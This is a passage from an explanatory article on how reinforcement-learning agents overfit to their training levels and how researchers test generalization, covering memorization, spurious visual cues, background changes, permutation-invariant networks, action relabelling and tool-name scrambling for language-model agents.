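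Random starts did expose that agent, but they did not expose a second agent, which had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. This agent had learned to find its way around from any starting point and had memorized which objects were valuable in each maze. It did well with both kinds of randomness, although it could not possibly do well on new mazes.

Making the actions stickier didn't distinguish agents trained on 10 mazes from those trained on 10,000 either. In the version the researchers mainly used, the maze sometimes executes the action the agent chose one step earlier, so the delay never exceeds one step. The 10-maze agent could still collect everything at a stickiness of 0.99. In a harsher version, which repeats the last action actually executed, high stickiness ruined every agent's score, by about the same amount whether it had trained on 10 mazes or 10,000.

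The maze study also used randomness during training, which is the use to compare with CoinRun. Agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly in the simplest type of maze, but their scores on new mazes improved somewhat. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the remaining overfitting, while the CoinRun researchers emphasize the improvement.

In the CoinRun experiment, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on 500 levels. The researchers tried two kinds of randomness. One replaced the agent's action with a random one at a fixed rate, and the other gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its own choices varied. Each improved scores on new levels by a similar amount, and by more than four established methods:

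- penalizing large weights in the network
- switching off random parts of the network during training
- covering parts of the picture with coloured rectangles
- rescaling the signals inside the network.

Some of that advantage may come from longer training. The agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, compared with 256 million for those with a penalty on large weights.

Both results make sense if randomness makes memorizing a level harder but not impossible. An agent that takes random actions strays from its usual route and has to cope with more of each level, so it gains less from a memorized route and more from a general skill such as jumping over an obstacle. CoinRun had a general skill to learn, so randomness helped. In a maze with random rewards there was none, and the layout was still the same on every visit, so the agent could keep memorizing. Only new levels can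 show whether an agent has memorized its training levels or learned a general skill, and Zhang and colleagues recommend holding some levels back from training even when the environment is noisy.

### Where the gap stands in 2026

For small networks that learn one game from scratch, the gap remains. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports scores from the 2020 Procgen competition after 8 million training steps, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. The winning team scored 0.61 on new levels when it trained on 200 levels per game and 0.77 when it trained on unlimited levels. The organizers' PPO baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37. The winner did far better than the baseline in both conditions, but training on only 200 levels lowered its score by about as much, 0.16 compared with 0.17 for the baseline.

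Recent work still finds that training on more levels helps, up to a point. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 others. They counted a level as won if the agent finished it at least once in ten attempts. With more training levels, an agent rewarded only for progress and finishing went from winning 9% of the test levels to 65%. One that also earned rewards for coins and power-ups went from 20% to 86%. A third, with a bonus for killing enemies, peaked at 82% with 10,000 training levels and fell to 68% with 50,000.

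Arimura and colleagues suggest that the fall may have occurred because total training time was fixed, so agents with more levels had less practice on each. They didn't report scores on the training levels, and they kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies. Their results therefore show how performance on unseen levels changes with the size of the training set, but not how large the gap is between performance on training levels and unseen ones.

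A gap can also be hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with a player that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. A PPO policy gives each action a probability, so the tester can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. The table shows average returns on unseen levels after 8 million steps for four of the games.

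| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained network scored five times as much as random play when it sampled its actions and half as much when it always took the most probable one. One explanation is that an agent that always takes its most probable action can repeat a mistake forever, while one that samples eventually does something else. Mohanty and colleagues report that a team in the 2020 competition had noticed its agent getting stuck in one place when a wrong action led back to the same state. Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents, but in nine the test code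 did not explicitly specify how to select actions.

Heist shows why the random score matters. After 25 million steps, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, where random play earned 3.54. On new levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play, so there was no measurable sign that they had kept any of their ability. Someone who saw only the two agent scores might conclude that they had kept almost half of it.

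It is just as easy to mistake a small gap for good performance. Keshari's CoinRun agents had a gap of only 0.02, but they were weak on both sets of levels. These agents had a small training budget and mostly fell short of what standard Procgen training achieves, so their results are not an estimate of the best that current methods can do.

### Cues that every level shares

Each of these gaps was measured on levels from a single generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, also tested agents on human-designed levels. They wrote generators for four simple games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. In one training method, the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

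In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, agents trained this way won 57% of episodes on new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none on the five human-designed levels. Testing only on new generated levels would have made the agents seem fairly good at Frogs, when they had learned to play only the levels this generator makes.

Justesen and colleagues looked for the difference by reducing each level to a point on a two-dimensional map. One human-designed Frogs level lay far from the rest because it had a river on the starting row, a feature the generator never produced. The other four lay close to a group of generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed on those four too.

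The outcome also depended on the game. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges fire, an agent trained on the hardest generated levels earned 63% of the maximum score on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that skills learned on one generator's levels can sometimes carry over to levels designed by people.

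CoinRun has a simpler regularity, which is that the coin is always at the right-hand end. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, tried a player that chose at random between moving right and jumping right, and it completed about 62% of levels. The agents that had trained on 100 levels solved about 67% of new ones. The two figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but most of the new levels those agents solved may have required little more than heading right.

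The gap cannot reveal this. Suppose an agent's average score on new levels is $s$, and remembering its training levels adds a further $m$ on those levels. Then

$$\text{GenGap} = (s + m) - s = m$$

The value of $s$ cancels out, whatever it comes from. If the training and test levels are random samples from the same generator and the gap is too large to be chance, some of the training score must depend on the particular levels in the training set. The agent could have remembered a route, a background or the position of an enemy, and the gap doesn't show which. An agent with a large gap may still have learned something general. The IMPALA agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels had a gap of 19 points and still solved 80% of new levels.

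An agent can do equally well on training and test levels by relying on a cue that both sets share, like the flag that was always on the right in the corridors. IMPALA agents trained on unlimited levels solved 98% of CoinRun levels, with no gap between training and test. They might have learned to go to the coin, or to go right while avoiding obstacles. Both rules work on every level the generator can produce, so testing on more seeds would not show which one the agents learned. The tester would have to move the coin to find out.

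Testing on levels from a second source can help show whether an agent relies on a cue only if those levels lack the cue. Justesen and colleagues suspected that their agents found it relatively easy to learn where to go in Frogs because the goal is always at the top of the screen. The goal is also at the top in the human-designed levels, so an agent that had only learned to go up would have the same advantage there.

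## Changing the picture while the game stays the same

Moving the coin changes both the game and the picture. A tester can also change only the observation function, which determines what the agent sees, for example by recolouring the background or adding lines to the screen. The rules, the rewards and the positions of the objects stay the same.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, a test suite built on a simple platform game, work out what such a change does to an agent that acts on the current picture alone. If $O(o \mid s)$ is the probability of seeing picture $o$ in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ in that state with probability

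$$\pi_O(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O(o \mid s)$$

Replacing the pictures $O$ with new pictures $O'$ has exactly the same effect on the score as keeping the old pictures and changing the agent's behaviour from $\pi_O$ to $\pi_{O'}$. Any drop in score therefore comes from the agent acting differently in the same situations, not from harder rules.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

In the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, a timer and scoreboard sit in the top-left corner of the screen. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until the agents earned a reward of 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 other levels.

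To see what the agents were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, and clouds and textures in the background, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that has played a level many times could use the timer to tell which move comes next, without looking at the obstacles.

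Saliency maps alone are weak evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims based on such maps and found that only three had further experimental support. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, the map no longer highlighted the gap in the same way.

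Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000. This shows that the scoreboard held enough information to earn that reward on the training levels, but it doesn't prove that agents with the full picture relied on it. In another experiment, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on unseen levels rose for both network designs from the CoinRun experiments, from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA.

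These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. Hiding the scoreboard took information away from the agents, so it probably helped because they had been using that information in a way that failed on new levels. But the gains were only about 10%, and the test scores were still far below 5,000. Even allowing for differences between the levels, the scoreboard was probably a small part of the problem.

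### Features that differ from level to level

Song and colleagues call this problem observational overfitting, and describe it with a simple scheme. On level $\theta$, the agent's observation of state $s$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$$

The function $f$ produces features that look the same on every level, such as the character and its enemies. The function $g_\theta$ produces features particular to one level, such as its background, and $h$ combines the two into a picture. Both sets of features depend on the same state, so on any one level the agent can track its progress as well from the background as from the objects. The next level has a different $g_\theta$, so anything the agent learned from the old background is useless there.

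A policy that uses only $f$ can be optimal on every level, so these tests meet Irpan and Song's condition. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the levels are all one environment seen through many observation functions. On their account, an agent that fails on a new background has the same problem as an image classifier that fails on a new photograph.

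Song and colleagues first tried the scheme on a standard control problem, the linear quadratic regulator. The state is a list of numbers, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and the penalty depends on the squares of the state and action. The policy is also linear, so each action is a weighted sum of the numbers the agent observes.

By default, the agent observed 1,100 numbers. The first 100 were the signal, which $f$ computed from the state the same way on every level. The other 1,000 were the noise, which $g_\theta$ computed from the same state with a random matrix that differed between levels. An agent that had learned a level's matrix could get everything it needed to know about the state from the noise.

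A single training level has infinitely many optimal policies, because the agent can use the signal, the noise or any mixture of the two. Only one policy is optimal across all possible levels, and it ignores the noise. The trained policies' generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so four times as many noise dimensions would roughly double the gap.

For a one-step version of the problem, the researchers proved that a gap must exist after training by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that most reduces the error. In the full problem, they shrank the gap by adding linear layers to the policy. Several linear layers in a row can't compute anything that one can't, so the gap depends on how a network learns as well as on what it can represent.

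### A shortcut with two gains

A much smaller example shows how this kind of overfitting arises. Suppose the agent sees two numbers, $s$ and $cs$, and should output $s$. The first could be the position of the character and the second the position of a cloud, with $c$ fixed on each level. The agent multiplies the two numbers by gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ and adds the results, so its output is

$$k_1 s + k_2 c s$$

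On a training level with $c = 1$, the output is correct whenever $k_1 + k_2 = 1$, so gains of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both fit perfectly. If both gains start at zero, gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the two inputs are identical on this level and every step changes both gains by the same amount.

On a new level with $c = -1$, an agent with gains of (0.5, 0.5) outputs $0.5s - 0.5s = 0$, whatever the state. The correct answer is still there in its first input. An agent with gains of (1, 0) outputs $s$, as it should. A single changed copy of the level therefore separates two policies that had identical training scores. For any pair of gains that fits the training level, the error at a new value of $c$ is

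$$(k_1 + c k_2)s - s = k_2(c - 1)s$$

The error depends on how heavily the agent relies on the shortcut and how much the tester changes it. Setting $c = 0$, which is like blacking out the scoreboard, cuts the (0.5, 0.5) agent's output to half the correct value.

If the agent trains on both levels, its gains must satisfy $k_1 + k_2 = 1$ and $k_1 - k_2 = 1$. The only solution is (1, 0), so the variation removes the shortcut.

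This works because an agent with two fixed gains can't treat the two levels differently. A neural network can, for example by averaging its inputs when they have the same sign and taking half their difference (first minus second) when they have opposite signs. That rule is correct on both training levels, but on a level with $c = 3$ it outputs $2s$. For a flexible network, variation makes a shortcut more complicated to learn but doesn't rule it out.

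The amount of variation needed to prevent memorization depends on the network. Song and colleagues turned the numbers in their control problem into images and showed the agents only the level-specific part, so that no policy could work on every level. The small network from the Sonic experiment could memorize 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorize two but not five. A larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorize even two, so more capacity did not mean more memorization here.

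### Driving videos and extra lines

Researchers still test with changes of this kind. *VIGOR* (2026), for example, uses seven, including new background colours, new object colours and background videos.

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, an early study with video backgrounds, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black background of 16 Atari games with clips from a set of 840 driving videos and trained agents with four algorithms. The agents failed completely in some games, but their scores fell only a little in others.

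For a few games, the researchers also tried a background of random flickering dots. In Amidar, two of the algorithms scored almost as well with the dots as with a black background, but much worse with the videos, so the moving shapes in the videos seem to have mattered more than the loss of the plain background. In Beam Rider, none of the algorithms learned a good policy with either the dots or the videos, so breaking up the plain background was enough to prevent it.

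These agents were trained and scored with clips from the same set of videos. Their results show that learning a game against a busy background is hard, but not whether an agent trained on a black background had come to depend on that background.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau ran the same comparison on four simulated bodies that learn to move forwards, such as a one-legged hopper. Putting a video in place of the floor made little difference. When they replaced the whole picture with random noise, two algorithms learned to move just as well. The researchers concluded that the policies were open-loop and ignored the picture. The noise experiment shows that the tasks can be solved without vision, but it doesn't show that agents given real pictures ignored them. Even so, a small drop in performance after a change of picture is evidence of good vision only if the task requires vision, because an agent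 that ignores the picture would pass the test too.

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on ordinary Breakout until it scored 302. They then tested it zero-shot on a version with added shapes that had no effect on the ball, the paddle or the bricks. They also tested the same agent with a translator, a separate network that redraws each frame in the style of the original game.

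| Added to the screen | Score with the new picture | Score with the translated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| Square that moves between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

Adding a single rectangle to the image cut the agent's score by 99%. Recovering the score through further training on the changed game took at least as long as training a new agent from scratch.

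### Whether the network could have read the new picture

These collapses may show only that the new pictures were very unlike those the network was trained on. Training shapes a network's output on the pictures in its training data, and its output on very different pictures can be almost arbitrary. Shuffling all the pixels in a fixed order would also preserve all the information, yet nobody would expect a trained network to cope with the result. In Breakout, the added rectangle didn't remove any cue that the agent might have been using, so the collapse shows that the agent was fragile but not that it had learned a shortcut.

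Gamrian and Goldberg's other results partly address this objection. New agents trained from scratch on the version with the rectangle reliably scored over 300, so a network of this kind can learn to read that picture. With translated frames, the original agent scored at least 300 on all four versions, so it could still play, and the failure was in reading the altered picture. The researchers chose among translators by their game scores, and each figure in the table comes from one test game, but the difference between 3 and 362 is far too large for either to matter. The translation results don't show whether the agent should have been able to read the altered picture, because the translator removes the change that the test introduced.

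Human players can also serve as a control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) had people play Atari games and then altered versions of them. This can show that a change doesn't make the game harder for people. But people have years of experience seeing objects in different colours, and an agent trained on one game does not. In the same study, colour changes had very little effect on agents that received a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels, which again suggests that the weak step is reading the picture.

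A more direct control keeps the test picture the same and varies the training. Cherepanov and colleagues tested two groups of agents on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, which neither group had seen. Agents trained only on black lost 98.9% of their success rate, while those trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%. The network could therefore handle the test colours, and three training colours taught it most of what it needed, much as a second value of $c$ did in the example.

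Agents trained on a black background succeeded about 1% of the time on the new colours, whereas a player that ignores the screen and always moves right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time. The new background must have been making the agents' actions worse. The loss was smaller with photographs as backgrounds, even when agents had trained on only one. Those agents lost 9.6% on another photograph, and agents trained on three lost nothing. All these figures use the best score each agent reached at any point in training, so an agent taken at an arbitrary point could do worse.

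Variation helped less in a harder setting. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies in front of moving videos. Training with more videos improved scores on unseen ones at first, but the gains then levelled off.

Stone and colleagues also made the changes gradually, which is another way to answer the objection. They took agents trained on the plain scene and blended a video into the background. The best agents lost half their score when the video made up less than 10% of the blend. A video that faint leaves the body easy to see, so it is hard to call the picture unreadable. The same agents coped much better with new object colours, and their scores halved only at 60% of the maximum change.

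None of these controls shows which feature an agent depends on, but a tester can investigate this by comparing changes of similar size in different parts of the picture. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this in Breakout with ten agents for each of four algorithms. When they recoloured the bricks, agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN lost almost all their reward, while agents trained with PPO or A2C scored about the same as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

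The second change did less damage than the first, so unfamiliar pixels alone can't explain why the DQN agents failed. They must have been relying on how the bricks looked. Saliency maps had already suggested this, with about 60% of the highlighting on the bricks for the two DQN methods and about 20% for the others. Here an experiment supported the maps, whereas Atrey and colleagues found that most of the claims they examined had no such support.

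A2C's good result is surprising because Gamrian and Goldberg's agent used A3C, a close relative, and a single added rectangle ruined its performance. The studies used different networks, which may explain some of the contrast. The changes also differ in kind. A recoloured brick is still where a brick should be, whereas a new brick-sized rectangle in the middle of the screen could look like a brick in the wrong place. An agent may therefore tolerate one harmless change and fail on another that looks just as small, so a tester can't infer general robustness from one altered picture.

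## Shuffling the inputs and relabelling the actions

A shuffled screen contains the same information as the original, but an ordinary network can't use it because each input position has its own learned weights. A value moved to the third position is processed with the weights learned for the value that used to be there. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on the order of their inputs.

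### One module for every input

Their simplest example is a hard version of cart-pole, in which the agent must swing a pole upright and balance it. The agent receives five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's speed of rotation. Each number goes to its own small network module. The five modules have identical weights, so none can specialize in advance in a particular input, such as the cart's velocity.

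At each step, module $i$ combines its number $o_i$ with the agent's previous action and its own memory of earlier steps. The result is a list of numbers called a key, $k_i$. An attention mechanism then pools the modules' messages into a code of 16 numbers, from which the last layer of the network computes the action. The $j$-th number in the code is

$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \tanh\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) o_i$$

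Here $q_j$ is a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the observations, $\sqrt{d}$ is a fixed scaling factor, and tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Each number in the code is therefore a weighted sum of the five inputs, and each input's weight depends on its key, not its position.

Suppose a shuffle moves the cart's velocity from slot 2 to slot 5. Module 5 receives the numbers that module 2 would have received. The two modules have the same weights and start the episode with the same memory, so module 5 produces the key that module 2 would have produced. The velocity's term moves from second place in the sum to fifth, which doesn't change the total. The code is therefore the same at every step, and so is the action. This holds for any weights, even before training. Tang and Ha ran the same episode with and without a shuffle and got identical codes.

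The table gives average scores and standard deviations over 1,000 test episodes. The ordinary network can only take a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers trained a second network for the tests with ten inputs.

| Agent | Five inputs | Five inputs, shuffled | Ten inputs (each one twice) | Five inputs and five of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on five | 593 ± 433 | 38 ± 120 | – | – |
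| Ordinary network, trained on ten | – | – | 593 ± 433 | 137 ± 242 |
| Permutation-invariant agent, trained on five | 472 ± 426 | 471 ± 426 | 471 ± 425 | 461 ± 410 |

Most of the standard deviations are very large. The starting positions and speeds varied widely, and the spread suggests that the agents failed almost completely in many episodes and did well in others. But with 1,000 episodes, the standard error of an average is at most about 14 points. The fall from 593 to 38 and the invariant agent's 121-point disadvantage in the original order are both far too large to be noise. The difference between 472 and 471 is well within the noise. The standard deviations don't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained the agents.

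After the shuffle, the ordinary network applied its weights to the wrong quantities. Even a network that had learned an excellent general rule for balancing poles would have failed for this reason, so the ordinary network's collapse is not evidence that it had memorized anything.

### The time it takes to identify an input

Tang and Ha attribute the invariant agent's lower score to the time each module needs to identify its input. A single reading of 0.3 could be a position, a velocity or the sine of an angle, but a series of readings narrows the options.

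Sometimes even a series of values isn't enough to identify an input. In a walking robot, most of the inputs are joint angles and velocities, which have the same range and change in similar patterns. A module that also receives the previous action can detect whether its input changes when the agent moves a particular joint. On a simulated four-legged robot, the invariant agent averaged 2,576 with shuffled inputs, slightly below the 2,700 that an ordinary network averaged with its inputs in order. The ordinary network averaged 232 when its inputs were shuffled.

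Performance is worse if the order changes again during the episode. Each module may then receive a different quantity from the one its memory is based on, so the proof of invariance doesn't apply. When Tang and Ha reshuffled the inputs every 25 steps, the average score fell from 472 to 107 on cart-pole and from 2,576 to 2,053 for the robot. When they reshuffled every 500 steps, the scores were 407 and 2,548. In Pong, the agent saw the screen as shuffled patches of 6 by 6 pixels and won 21–0 when the order stayed fixed. When the patches were reshuffled every 25 steps, it lost by an average of 20 points.

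But modules don't always need time to adjust to a shuffle. *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (Pedersen and Risi, 2022) replaced the attention mechanism with a plain average of the modules' outputs. On a simpler cart-pole task with a maximum score of 500, its agent averaged 482 even when the inputs were shuffled every five steps. A version with no memory averaged 496, but such solutions proved much harder to evolve.

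An agent without memory can't learn during the episode which input is which, but it may not need to. A rule such as "push right if the inputs add up to more than zero" gives the same answer whatever order the inputs arrive in. A more elaborate rule that also ignores order may be enough for simple cart-pole. Passing a shuffling test therefore doesn't prove that an agent has identified its inputs.

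The design is also slow to train. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) changed how the attention mechanism uses the keys and cut training on the harder cart-pole task from six days to two on a single workstation. Its agents, like Tang and Ha's, can handle shuffled inputs but not shuffled actions.

### The first move after a relabelling

A module can identify an input by watching its signal, which arrives whether or not the agent acts, but the agent gets no information about an action until it tries that action. Tang and Ha note that an agent could cope with shuffled actions only if the environment gave it feedback on each one, including rewards.

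No design can avoid the resulting loss on the first move. Suppose an agent has $k$ buttons, each with a different effect, and exactly one effect is correct in the starting position. The tester assigns the effects to the buttons uniformly at random, without telling the agent.

Nothing the agent observes before its first move depends on the assignment. The probability $p_b$ that it presses button $b$ is therefore the same under every assignment. Of the $k!$ possible assignments, $(k-1)!$ give button $b$ the correct effect, so the chance that this button is correct is $(k-1)!/k! = 1/k$. Adding up over all the buttons gives

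$$P(\text{first move correct}) = \sum_b p_b \cdot \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

because the probabilities $p_b$ sum to 1.

When four buttons are randomly relabelled, an agent that always made the right first move before will now make it 25% of the time. This initial drop is the same whether the agent understands the game perfectly or memorized a list of button presses, so it is not evidence of memorization. If the tester instead ensures that every button changes its effect, an agent that trusts the old labels will always be wrong at first, but it had no way to know that the buttons had changed.

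Differences can appear from the second move onwards. The table shows the chance that an agent has found the correct button out of four by each move, assuming that wrong presses do nothing.

| Behaviour | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries each button once | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Presses buttons at random | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Keeps pressing the old button | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

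A tester can therefore measure how quickly an agent recovers. In the corridor with "left" and "right" swapped, an agent with memory could press "right" once, notice that its cell number had gone down, and press "left" from then on. It would reach the goal in five moves instead of the original three. Both runs earn the maximum return of 1, so the tester has to count moves to detect the delay.

Recovery speed has limits as a measure. If a wrong first move ends the game, no agent can recover. An agent that chooses its action from the current picture alone can't recover either, because the same picture always leads to the same action or the same odds of each action. Its failure reflects its lack of memory, whatever it learned about the game. An agent that has memorized the level can also recover quickly. If it has stored a route as "north, north, east", it can work out which buttons now produce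 those moves and follow the route.

### Agents trained to keep learning

To recover, an agent has to keep learning after its weights are fixed. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning train agents to do this, usually by using a recurrent network, which has a memory. The network receives its own previous action and reward as inputs and keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent may not learn to learn. Their example is a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. If the first arm pays much more in nearly all the training games, the network learns to pull that arm immediately and ignore the rewards.

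Suppose the first of two arms pays out 90% of the time and the second 10%. An agent that always pulls the first arm wins about 90 times in 100 pulls, but only about 10 times in 100 after the arms are swapped. An agent that responds to rewards loses a few pulls after the swap and then changes arms. The two agents may behave identically on the first pull.

Kirsch and colleagues built an agent that can't favour an arm based on its position. They replaced every weight in a small network with a tiny recurrent network. The tiny networks share the same weights and differ only in their memories, which start with random values, so the agent can tell two actions apart only through experience.

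The researchers trained this agent and an ordinary recurrent one on three control tasks with two or three actions each, always in the usual order. They then shuffled the observations and the actions. Over three training runs and 100 test runs, the symmetric agent performed as well as before, and the ordinary one failed. Each lifetime in training lasted 500 steps, so a few wrong actions at the start would have made little difference.

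The symmetric agent can also handle a different number of actions than it was trained on. Kirsch and colleagues trained it on bandits with 8 arms and tested it on bandits with 12, where each arm's payout rate was a random number between 0 and 1. Over 100 pulls, it fell 17 short of the best arm's expected winnings, as did an agent trained on 12 arms. Pulling arms at random would fall about 42 short.

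This flexibility is a disadvantage when nothing has changed. In a small grid world, hearts gave a reward of 1 and traps a reward of −1. The ordinary agent collected hearts from the start, while the symmetric agent began with rewards near zero and had to learn which object was which. A test with only the original rewards would therefore have favoured the ordinary agent. But when the researchers swapped the rewards, the ordinary agent couldn't adapt and collected traps, while the symmetric agent learned the new rule.

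### Larger and changing action sets

Another way to prepare an agent is to train it on many relabellings. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in a dark room with the goal in a fixed corner and randomly permuted actions. The researchers tested it on 20 permutations held out from training. Given 100 recorded steps from the room, the transformer worked out the best policy every time. Without any recorded steps, it was close to the best policy within one episode.

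Training on permutations doesn't always work. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, studied Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate another agent's whole learning history. In their version of the dark room, an action was a sequence of three moves, and the transformer trained on 50 such actions. Its success rate fell when the researchers reordered the actions or replaced them with new ones, and adding reordered action sets to the training data didn't help.

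The number of possible orders may be part of the reason. Fifty actions have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ orders, so training can include only a tiny fraction of them. Pedersen and Risi make a similar point about inputs. A network that has seen an object at two angles can often handle the angles in between, but nothing meaningful lies between two permutations.

Sinii and colleagues therefore changed the design so that the network couldn't learn fixed labels. At every training step, their version represents each action by a new random list of numbers, which stays the same throughout the history the network reads. Because the numbers are random, the network can learn what an action does only from what happened after earlier uses of it. The network outputs a list of numbers, and the agent picks an action whose list is similar. After training on the same 50 actions, the agent performed well on 75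 unseen ones and on all 125 together.

All these agents need time to experiment before the actions change again. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes a robotics project that rejected this approach because every action changed the set of available actions, so the agent had no time to learn what any of them did.

### Measuring recovery against a reference

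A count of extra moves is hard to interpret without a count of how many a good strategy would need. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) calculated the second count for language-model agents that use 28 software tools with meaningless names. Between tasks, seven of the names moved to different tools in a single cycle, and the agents got no warning.

An agent that has learned all the tools' old names can recover by following the cycle backwards. Suppose names A, B and C used to run "read", "search" and "list", and the agent wants "read". It calls A, which now runs "list". The old name for "list" was C, so it calls C, which now runs "search". The old name for "search" was B, so it calls B, which now runs "read". The agent has made two extra calls and knows the new names of all three tools.

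A cycle of seven takes six extra calls. Each task required four tools, and the chance that at least one of them had moved was about 71%, so the expected number of extra calls was 4.25 per task.

The best models almost always recovered, but they used many extra actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of the five-task episodes with moving names, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them. On tasks after the first, Gemini averaged 23.7 actions more than the five required, and Sonnet averaged 31.9 more. These excesses are 5.6 and 7.5 times the reference.

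The ratios overstate the effect of moving the names. The reference is for an agent that has already identified all 28 tools, but neither model had done so by the end of the first task, so both were still exploring. Gemini took 9.8 actions per later task when the names stayed the same and 28.7 when they moved. Sonnet took 16.4 and 36.9. The increases, about 19 actions for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, are still between four and five times the reference.

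Toh and colleagues also checked whether the models followed the cycle. Both models mostly recovered by searching instead. After finding a changed name, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

However, good performance after a hidden change doesn't prove that an agent learned from experience. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) studied a grid world where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards a wall. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the agent's next position. The gain was about 1.3 bits when averaged evenly over the grid, but about 0.1 bits under the conditions that a randomly moving agent met.

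Much of the gain disappeared because the agent's position already showed which way the wind had been blowing, so an agent with no memory could cope with the wind by using its current position. When the researchers moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the gain rose to about 1.0 bits. A tester who wants to measure learning from experience should therefore check what an agent can infer from the current observation alone.

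### Hidden and disclosed changes

The $1/k$ limit depends on the agent having no information about the new labels before it acts. If the agent can read a list of the new labels first, the proof no longer applies, because the agent's first choice can depend on the assignment. The policy "find the button with the effect you want and press it" can then be right every time, so the test satisfies Irpan and Song's principle that one policy should be optimal in every version.

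An Atari agent can't receive such a list. Its only input is the screen, which doesn't show what the joystick does. Some later game and robot agents receive descriptions of their actions. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the policy receives a numerical representation of each available action and chooses among actions that were not in its training. *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025) argues that written descriptions should help an agent adapt to a changed set of tools faster than arbitrary index numbers would.

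For a language-model agent, the tester can put the new labels in the tool documentation. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared hidden and disclosed labels by having Gemini 3.1 Pro use a robot arm to put a block or a banana on a plate. The model moved the arm with six commands, one for each direction. The researchers varied whether the commands had meaningful names or arbitrary symbols and whether the instructions explained what each command did, and ran 20 trials of each combination.

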